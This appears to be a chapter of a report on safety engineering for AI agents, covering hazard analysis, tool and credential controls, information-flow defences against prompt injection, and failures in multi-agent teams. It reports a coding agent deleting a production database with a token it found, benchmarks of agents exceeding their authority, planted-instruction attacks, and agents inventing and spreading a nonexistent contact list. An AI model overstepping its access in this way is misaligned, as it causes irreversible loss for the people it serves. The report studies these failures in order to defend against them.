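Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, starts with the functions of a system or the steps of a process. The analyst lists the ways each could fail and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Unlike STPA, FMEA then ranks the failures, using a priority number found by multiplying the three scores. A failure that scores 8, 3 and 5 gets 120 and ranks above one that scores 9, 2 and 4, which gets 72.

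*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to a text-to-image system. It drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. One author then led all the analyses, each of which took 10 to 12 hours. For the preparation of training data, FMEA produced 22 possible failures and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems in how teams communicated. For example, the team responsible for ethical guidelines might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

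The equal totals mean little. The paper presents the study as illustrative, and the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. A careful FMEA analyst might also have listed a late message as a failure. STPA has the advantage of making the analyst ask about timing for every command, including those that people give each other.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon went on to write PHASE, a guideline that adapts STPA for people with no training in system safety. They based it on three cases:

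- software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies;
- a program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes;
- image generators that artists use for storyboards.

The researchers drew three control diagrams for each case and found that the steps of STPA needed few changes. In the sepsis case, a diagram can show whether the software's warning is feedback or a command. The warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but it becomes a command if the hospital requires them to act on it, in which case the software controls the doctor.

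The most common unsafe control actions in these cases were malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. Others came from poor design decisions, misuse or bad communication between teams. STPA therefore covers failures of parts as well as dangerous interactions.

The evidence that PHASE helps is thin. Four graduate students tried a draft, and their comments improved its wording, but the study did not measure whether PHASE helped them find more hazards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewees' interest in STPA depended on concrete evidence that it worked. They liked the structure of both methods but expected adoption to require training, time and different incentives.

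STPA's results also depend heavily on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and identify different hazards. The method makes these choices visible so that others can challenge them, but it doesn't determine which choice is right.

The lack of probabilities is also a practical problem, because a company that finds forty unsafe control actions and can address only ten has to rank them. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs because the necessary data were not public, and they thought estimates would look more precise than they were. FMEA's scores don't avoid this problem, since for a new AI system they may be little more than guesses. The shop has better data, because it can count slow replies in its own logs.

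Finally, STPA may miss a gradual decline in a company's checks. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in work can combine. At their imagined company, managers grant exceptions to access rules, engineers delete alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more code each month. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken all the checks. A new model can also suddenly make the existing checks unsuitable, so the company would have to repeat its analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and could not confirm that any of this happens in practice.

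### When a language model does the analysis

STPA is slow. If a system has five controllers that can each give six commands, analysts must consider four ways each command could be unsafe, which makes 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 questions before anyone looks for causes. This workload makes it appealing to give the job to a language model.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes a method in which models list the components in a specification and an ordinary program combines them with the possible unsafe actions. Recall, the share of the correct items that a model finds, levelled off at about 92% across models. That may not be enough for a safety analysis, because the missing 8% could include the most important item. If a model overlooks a component, the analysis will also leave out that component's unsafe actions.

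Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that works on a similar principle. A program creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each blank or explain why it doesn't apply. This stops the model from skipping a combination, but the model also draws the control structure, so the program creates no blanks for commands the model leaves out.

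The number of unsafe control actions listed depended heavily on the model, averaging 45 per system for one and 183 for another across a car's automatic brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison, so it is unclear whether the longer lists contain more real dangers or just more text.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. They found hazards including a model call that left no record, a report that went out with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steered the analysis. In response, they wrote eight rules, such as keeping a log of every call and blocking the release of a report that fails its checks.

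When two strong models used the tool to analyse its own design, their output touched on all eight rules, while a weaker pair's touched on only three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that strong models can derive the rules from the design, but the models had those rules in their instructions at the time. Analyses of the car's brakes under the same instructions almost never mentioned the rules, which suggests that the models were not just repeating what they had read. The measure is shaky because it relied on a keyword search. With no rules in its instructions, the weaker pair touched on six of the eight, twice as many as with the full set. The researchers also report that an earlier finding, that stronger instructions led to better coverage, disappeared when they repeated the experiment under tighter settings.

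A separate set of 21 rules, about how to write an analysis, had a clearer effect. The rules raised the tool's average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the tool finds more hazards.

Automated analysis can also produce more requirements than people can practically read. Hong and colleagues ran an automated STPA tool on the medical-records assistant and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They took a random 4% and condensed that sample to 38. This was reasonable for a study of whether code can enforce such requirements, but a hospital could not discard the other 96% unread, and reading them all would take up much of the time automation had saved.

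### Agents with no fixed set of tasks

The calendar agent has three tools and one job, so an analyst can examine every command it might give. A general-purpose agent may be able to browse the web, run programs and send messages for any purpose its user thinks of. The command "run this program" covers a practically unlimited number of actions, and whether an action is safe depends on the task.

Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent for this reason. Hong and colleagues found the same divide when they reviewed 80 published tests of agent safety and security. None of the 55 tests of general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent to follow across all its tasks, while five of the 25 tests of specialised agents did. That is still a small share, but it suggests that such rules are feasible where the agent's job is limited.

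*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a new set of rules for each task. An agent asked to summarise one user's inbox has no reason to send money, but an agent asked by another user to refund whoever sent money last week does. A fixed rule that allows payments exposes the first user to theft, and one that forbids them makes the second user's request impossible. Sapien, developed at Google, has a language model write the rules from the user's request before the agent begins. For the refund, the agent must first list past transactions. It can then pay only a sender and an amount listed in the past week's transactions.

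Hong and colleagues had already objected that this kind of approach relies on a model to write the rules that are supposed to make relying on a model unnecessary. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the model writing the rules sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker can't influence it through a malicious email or web page. This model also has a narrower job than the agent.

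The results partly support both sides. Even when an attacker was assumed to control the agent completely, Sapien's rules excluded 93–95% of attacks in one set of tests and 62–85% in another with longer tasks. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the rules as without them. This is a large improvement for an agent that nobody could analyse in advance, but it is far from a guarantee.

Vague requests lead to loose rules, and Sapien does not judge whether the request itself is harmful. In the gym waiting list case, rules based on the customer's request might have allowed the agent to remove a stranger, because the stranger had no part in the request. An STPA analyst would have counted the other people on the list as stakeholders from the start. Even for a general-purpose agent, that analysis could produce a few rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on cancelling other people's bookings.

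## Controls between a model and its tools, data and credentials

A safety constraint works only if something enforces it. For an AI agent, the obvious place to enforce it is between the model and the things it can affect. A model produces only text, which other software has to turn into actions such as making a payment or deleting a file, so engineers can put a control at each step of that process.

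### The path of one tool call

Suppose the shop's model asks for a $40 refund on an order. The request passes through several places where the shop or its suppliers can intervene:

1. The harness hands the request to the gate, which checks it against fixed rules.
2. The harness adds a *credential*, such as a password or a *token* (a string of characters that works like a key), to show the payment company that the shop authorised the request. *Least privilege* means giving each part only the access its present task needs, so this token should permit refunds but not transfers to new accounts. It should also expire within minutes, so that a forgotten copy soon becomes useless. The model never needs to see it.
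3. The call runs somewhere. An agent under test should work in *staging*, a copy of the system for trying things out, with no route to *production*, the live system.
4. A limit on spending or on the number of calls caps the total damage. If the shop allows $2,000 of refunds a day, a fault that gets past every other check can cost no more than that before someone has to look.
5. The payment company carries out the instruction, immediately or after a delay. If refunds wait until the evening, the clerk can still cancel one.
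6. If something goes wrong with data, the shop restores a backup, provided that the credential that destroyed the original could not also destroy the copy.

Engineers used all of these long before language models existed. Their absence explains most of what happened to a small company called PocketOS.

### How PocketOS lost its database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides booking and payment software to car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database.

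The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single delete command. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. Railway's software at once deleted the volume and the backups Crane could see. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

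| Step | Control that could have stopped it or limited the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent looks for a way around the mismatch | Instructions against irreversible commands, which were in place and failed |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | Isolation that lets the agent read only the files for its task |
| The token works for the whole account | A token that can only manage domains |
| The agent sends the command to Railway | A gate that holds deletions for approval, or a network rule that keeps staging work away from production |
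| Railway deletes the volume at once | A delay during which the customer can undo the deletion |
| The visible backups disappear too | A copy elsewhere, under a different credential |

The gate would have been harder to build than it appears from the table. A coding agent can usually run any command a programmer could, so a gate that checks only tool names can't distinguish the deletion from any other command. It would have to interpret the command itself, which may be hidden inside a longer program. A limit on the token or the network doesn't depend on how the agent phrases its request. Limits on spending or frequency would not have helped, since one call did all the damage.

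Crane says every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says customers could already restrict a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating one didn't make this option obvious. Crane needed a limit on what the token could do, and these restrictions only limit where it works. A token restricted to the production project could presumably still have been used to delete that project's database.

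They also differ on backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept disaster-recovery copies at another site, and it eventually recovered the data. But on the Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. A backup that the customer doesn't know about may not prevent this kind of disruption, even if the data is later recovered.

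The most avoidable gap was the missing delay. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that a person could undo them, but commands from other software, including the agent, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. It also encourages agents to connect through a service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Any destructive tool in that set would still need a delay or an approval, so Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" goes too far.

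After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is better treated as more generated text, because a model's later account is not a reliable record of what produced the command.

Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze", which evidently left its write access in place. Fortune (2026) described a coding agent that erased an engineer's live website and database after a set-up mistake on a new laptop left the software unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. A separate credential for production might have prevented this second deletion, but a stricter instruction would not have, because the software was working from wrong information about the system.

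### How often agents exceed their authority

A few incidents can't show how often agents go beyond their users' instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this under test conditions in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user has not authorised. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes any listed action, even if no harm follows or the agent never finishes the task. For example, if a user asks the agent to consult a forum to find out why a program won't compile, the agent may read the forum, but posting there from the user's account is a violation.

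Zhang and colleagues ran all 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. The harness mattered for some models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13.5% in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

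The benchmark also has 87 matched pairs of tasks that differ in the kind of pressure on the agent. One version of each task has malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads. The other has ordinary pressure, such as a vague request, an out-of-date instruction or an easy shortcut. Agents broke the limits in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions. Developers may have trained models harder against planted instructions than against excessive helpfulness, though the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. PocketOS resembles the ordinary cases, since neither account mentions an attacker.

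The 19.2% figure comes from tasks built around situations that encourage agents to overstep, so it is not an estimate for everyday use. The researchers left the forbidden actions possible to measure whether the models would avoid them on their own. The figure shows how often outside controls would have had something to catch in those situations. It may be somewhat low even for them, because an agent could also overstep in ways that were not on the list.

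Least privilege would prevent many of these violations. An agent with read-only access to the forum can't post there. But in another task, the user asks the agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and the violation is sending the full records, which include unreleased recordings and guest lists. The task requires both reading the records and sending messages, so the deployer can't remove either permission. The deployer needs a rule about which data the agent may send where.

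### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control can enforce such rules, using labels for trustworthiness as well as secrecy. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places its use for agents in a tradition going back to Denning's 1976 work. Recent interest is mainly due to *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions contained in outside text, such as a web page or an email.

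The central rule is that an output takes the strictest label of its inputs. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people or organisations allowed to read the data and t is its level of trust. Anything the agent produces from two sources has the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

When data from two sources is combined, only those allowed to read both sources may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted source. Software then allows a tool call if every recipient is allowed to read the data and the data is at least as trustworthy as the tool requires.

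Suppose one of the shop's support staff asks an agent to sort out a missing parcel for a customer, Ana. The agent reads a public web page about delivery problems and then opens Ana's record.

| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Ana's record | Ana, shop staff, payment company | Trusted |
| Whatever the agent writes after reading both | Ana, shop staff, payment company | Untrusted |

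The agent now asks for a refund. The payment company may read the data, so the secrecy check passes, but the software blocks the refund because refunds require trusted input. It would also block an email to the courier, who is not on the list of readers. It could allow an email to Ana if the shop accepts untrusted text in messages to customers. The software does all this without checking whether the web page contains anything malicious. If the agent had asked for the refund before opening the page, the software would have allowed it.

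Although the amount and the card come from Ana's trusted record, the decision to refund her is untrusted because the agent may have made it based on what the page said. *SPA* (2026) therefore checks the label of the circumstances that led to a call as well as the labels of the call's details, and rejects the call if any of them is insufficiently trusted.

If the refund is legitimate, the shop needs a way to issue it. A manager could approve it. In the system Kravchenko and colleagues built, an approval covers one exact call and can't be reused for another amount or customer. Alternatively, the shop could keep the page out of the main conversation. A temporary branch of the agent reads the page and returns only a value from a fixed list, such as "delivered", "delayed" or "lost", and the harness discards the rest. Instructions in the page can then no longer reach the main conversation, but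 the page can still cause a false "lost". Kravchenko and colleagues state that a fixed format doesn't guarantee a true answer, so the shop must decide whether to trust it. The gate's cap limits the loss from a false answer to the price of Ana's order.

### What the protection costs in finished work

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) measured how such rules affect ordinary work. It compared a basic agent with a new design, FIDES, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of attacks hidden in the data. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass the text on unread, or use a separate model without tools to extract something from it.

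The model was GPT-4o, which is now old. The percentages show how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, but none succeeded against either design once checks were added. FIDES recovered much of the work lost to the checks in three settings. It did worse in travel, where the checks rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o had trouble using its additional mechanisms. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

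Some of the remaining failures are not caused by the model. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. Costa and colleagues' checks are designed to block this, because outside text would determine where money goes. The labels don't show whether a bill is genuine or forged, so someone has to approve the payment or vouch for the file.

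CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two roles more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails, web pages and other outside text. An interpreter runs the program, labels each extracted value and calls the tools. A planted instruction can change a value, such as the text of a summary, but it can't add a step to the program. The interpreter can also check the labels before each tool call to stop a corrupted value from going somewhere harmful.

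*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the early results as nearly complete protection on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Newer tests found a larger loss of task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models, with and without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5. The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited messages between agents, and an extended version of CaMeL stopped those too. These figures measure only the protection of the plan, because the researchers switched off the rules about where data may go.

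On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model must write its program before it sees any data, so the researchers had to document every tool's output format in advance. Otherwise, the programs would often have failed.

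It is unclear whether strong models still need this protection, since none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Real attackers also adapt, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a larger exercise in which people found successful attacks against every leading model they tried. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because recent models resist its attacks unaided. AgentDojo can therefore no longer measure how much protection adds for the best models. A deployer has to weigh the lost tasks against the harm from one successful attack. Losing 13 points makes little sense for an agent that summarises public news, but may be acceptable for one that handles payroll.

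Much of the loss comes from what happens after a call is blocked. Kravchenko and colleagues' system tells the agent which approvals or other routes could make a rejected call acceptable. On 20 simulated office scenarios, it completed 87–91% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. One model's completion rate fell to 35% without the suggested routes and to 56.5% without the temporary branches, but no attacks succeeded in either case. The researchers designed the scenarios themselves, so the high completion rates may not carry over to other work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a related system that reduces interruptions by showing the model the labels and rules, so that it can account for them when planning, and by asking a person only about calls that fail a check.

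### Wrong labels and unreliable tools

A guarantee based on labels depends on how accurate the labels are. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one attack in the benchmark used, so a perfect score is not very surprising. A deployer has no list of future attacks and will miss some fields or mark too many.

FIDES and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trusted, which is reasonable for an employee's assistant. But in the shop's original system, the user is a customer who can type anything. If the shop labels customers' messages as trusted, a dishonest customer can direct the agent. If it labels them as untrusted, the agent can't issue a refund without an approval or some other exception. Here, the simple gate that compares each refund with the original sale is probably more useful than either design.

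Labels also tend to spread. Once an agent has read something secret, everything it writes afterwards counts as secret, which is called *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in thousands of artificial tasks with up to 20 tool calls each. They found that giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents slowed the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. They conclude that deployers also need ways to remove labels safely. The simulation didn't use a language model and counted calls with a sensitive label, so it doesn't show how much real work a deployer would lose.

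*Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce label creep by estimating which inputs influenced a call and keeping only their labels. A strict rule then blocked all 34 attack calls, but with so few attempts, the true share that gets through could still be as high as about 8%. The estimates of influence can also be wrong, so this approach gives up part of the guarantee in exchange for fewer blocked calls.

Many tools have no labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has only a few optional ones and advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how trustworthy its output is. A company can probably rely on such declarations for tools it built itself. An outside supplier might get them wrong or lie, so Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted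 suppliers or requiring independent certification.

Kravchenko and colleagues let a deployer start with unlabelled tools. Their software marks the results from these tools as "unknown" and lets the agent keep working until a sensitive call depends on them. It then obtains a label from a source the deployer has approved, or refuses the call. Before each call, the software also checks the tool's declaration. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step, because a later check would happen after the email was sent. After the call, the software compares what the tool returned with what it had declared, which can keep mislabelled data out of the agent's conversation but can't undo an email the tool has already sent.

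A tool can also report its results wrongly. Kravchenko and colleagues' software can enforce a rule such as "only one refund per order" by checking its log of completed actions. But if a payment goes through and the confirmation never arrives, the log shows no refund and the software allows a second one. A better label would not prevent this, so it needs the same remedies as the shop's earlier double refund.

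## Controls between AI agents run by one organisation

The tool at the other end of a link may itself be an AI agent. Companies often split a job between an *orchestrator*, an agent that plans the work and assigns parts of it, and *sub-agents*, which each have their own instructions and see only some of the conversation. Passing a task or result from one agent to another is called a *handoff*. A company that runs all the agents can change any agent or link, which it couldn't do if some of the agents belonged to another organisation.

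Suppose the shop replaces its one agent with three, which read customers' messages, trace parcels and issue refunds.

| What passes between agents | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A task | The message agent writes "refund Ana for the vase", and the refund agent refunds her whole order |
| A result | The parcel agent guesses that a parcel is lost, and the refund agent pays without checking |
| A belief | One agent notes that the courier is on strike, the others copy the note, and it stays in their memories after the strike ends |
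| Data | An agent that handles Ana's and Ben's cases together mentions Ana's address to Ben |
| Authority | The message agent may approve only $50. It asks for $200, and the refund agent, which can pay any amount, assumes that somebody has approved it |

Each agent here makes an ordinary mistake or a reasonable assumption, and the harm comes when the next agent acts on it.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The runs used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, with a language model doing most of the labelling. About 32% of the failures (not of the runs) were miscoordination, such as an agent withholding information or not asking for a missing detail. The others came from the design of the system or from poor checking of results. The 32%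 figure depends on how the labeller assigns causes, since one failure can have several interacting causes, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out.

### Handoffs with required fields

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The contractor wants to attend a conference the following week and stay two nights near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a second agent, which books travel.

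| Detail | Handoff in free text | Handoff with required fields |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Next week" | An exact date |
| Departure airport | Missing, so the booking agent assumes the head office's airport | Empty, so the booking agent stops and asks |
| Cabin class | Missing, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive | Empty, so the booking agent stops and asks |
| Result | A business-class ticket from the wrong airport | The chatbot gets the details from the contractor before the agent books anything |

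The chatbot's free-text message was accurate, and the booking agent's assumptions were usually right. A form helps because an empty field is easy to detect, while nobody can list everything a paragraph leaves out. An ordinary program could reject the incomplete form, so the control wouldn't depend on the booking agent noticing the gap.

But a chatbot that has to supply a departure airport might enter the head office's airport, leaving the form complete but wrong. To prevent this, the form needs to record the source of each value, such as the contractor's own answer or a staff record. A form also loses information its designer didn't anticipate, such as the contractor mentioning that they use a wheelchair. A notes box would keep this information, but then the booking agent would have to interpret free text again.

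Reid and colleagues rate required fields among the most effective controls on handoffs, but Cemri and colleagues concluded that standard message formats are often not enough by themselves. *ToMAS* (2026) summarises earlier work in which fixed roles and procedures reduced design failures but left misalignment between agents. Even when messages arrived intact, agents often failed to combine what each knew.

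### How errors spread through a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. They gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

| Arrangement | Average share of tasks failed | Extra turns of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.4% | None |
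| Independent agents, whose answers are joined without comparison | 63.0% | 58% |
| Agents that debate with each other | 52.3% | 263% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 53.7% | 285% |
| A coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 54.8% | 515% |

The researchers also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that a coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. The independent agents failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as one agent (63.0 ÷ 53.4), and the amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams. It is safer to conclude that a team does worse than one agent if nothing compares its agents' answers, and that a coordinator removes this loss on average but needs nearly four times as many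 turns.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, traced a single false claim through six widely used frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that started the job. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even in teams that had a reviewer. In teams with a supervisor, a false claim planted with the supervisor reached everyone, but one planted with a worker reached only 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in another.

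Their mathematical model helps to explain why a claim can spread so far. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a false claim after reading it from one other agent. If it reads the claim from *n* agents in the same round, and each is an independent chance to adopt it, the probability of adoption is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.

For teams in which every agent reads every other, the researchers estimated β at 0.37, so an agent that reads the claim from three others has a 75% chance of adopting it. The model also includes δ, the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. In a fully connected team of four, a false claim tends to spread at first if 3β is greater than δ. Here 3β is 1.11, while the estimates of δ for the different team structures were all between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

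This was a severe test because models are trained to follow their instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final result in at most 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task, but in 47% for one combination. Many everyday mistakes will therefore not reach the final result, but a mistake in the orchestrator's plan is more dangerous because sub-agents receive the plan as instructions. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

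Xie and colleagues' remedy is a software layer that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns those that the record contradicts to the sender. It marks the rest as unverified or checks them against outside evidence. This stopped the false claim from reaching the final result in at least 89% of runs. Checking everything is slow, so one setting checks new claims only when they come from agents that many others depend on. A false claim that gets into the confirmed record would do lasting damage, because the layer would then use it to judge later messages.

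Reviewers often miss errors because they check only the piece of work in front of them. In a forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who compares the Sydney ticket with the booking agent's notes will find that they match. The reviewer would need the contractor's original message to see that the contractor never named an airport. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of the output against the overall task, success rose by 15.6%, but many failures remained.

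### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, as may a second model used as the shop's gate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

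Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options that would mislead unrelated models too, but the cause makes little difference to a company choosing a checker.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily correct errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, perhaps partly because weaker models outvoted it. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

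Discussion between agents can make their answers worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also describes a forecasting team in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Reid and colleagues suggest having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, and varying the order in which agents contribute. They also recommend mixing models, but the evidence for that is weak so far. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing benchmark, and those under a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

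### The contact list that never existed

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. Each model has its own computer and writes its own memory. In May 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create the list, and made an empty file with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

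Four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline summarised by a model, adds that the false claim had spread through the agents' memories and that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there.

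The four agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they did not all share a developer. o3 invented the list, and the others only had to accept it. AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to take claims at face value and save them as facts. Using different models may reduce the chance that several agents independently make the same mistake, but it does less to stop one agent's mistake from spreading. A single case can't show how much using different models helps in general, and Reid and colleagues still consider it a real but limited barrier.

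They suggest that *provenance records*, which state who created a file and on what evidence, would have helped. The record for this file might have read "created by Claude Sonnet 3.7 at o3's request; no source; no entries". An agent that found the file could then have seen that the file existed only because of o3's claim and so was not evidence for that claim.

A label on the file would not have removed the claim from the chat or the agents' memories, which would have needed their own labels. The agents might well have ignored a label, since they persisted despite an empty file and repeated corrections from people. Provenance is more useful when software acts on it. For example, the harness could have stopped agents from saving the list as a fact until one of them produced a source, and stored the organisers' correction where no agent could overwrite it. Nobody has rerun the event with such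 records, so their effect is unknown.

### Keeping data and authority within limits

Agents can also pass on information that is true but private. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings leaked private information in about 40% of cases, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Those models are now old, but one remedy doesn't depend on the model. The shop can give each customer's case a separate *context*, the text a model can see when it writes. An agent that has never seen Ana's address can't reveal it to Ben. Memories and shared files have to be kept separate as well.

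An orchestrator that collects results from both cases could still mix them up. To avoid this, it can work with placeholders such as "customer's address", which software replaces with the real address only after checking that the recipient may have it. But an agent that sees one case at a time won't notice that twenty customers have received vases from the same faulty batch. The shop could pass on a count of complaints per product, without the customers' details.

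The $200 refund in the first table is an example of the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without permission gets a more powerful party to act for them. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose treating each delegation as a contract that can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. An agent may do only what every contract in the chain allows:

allowed = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃,

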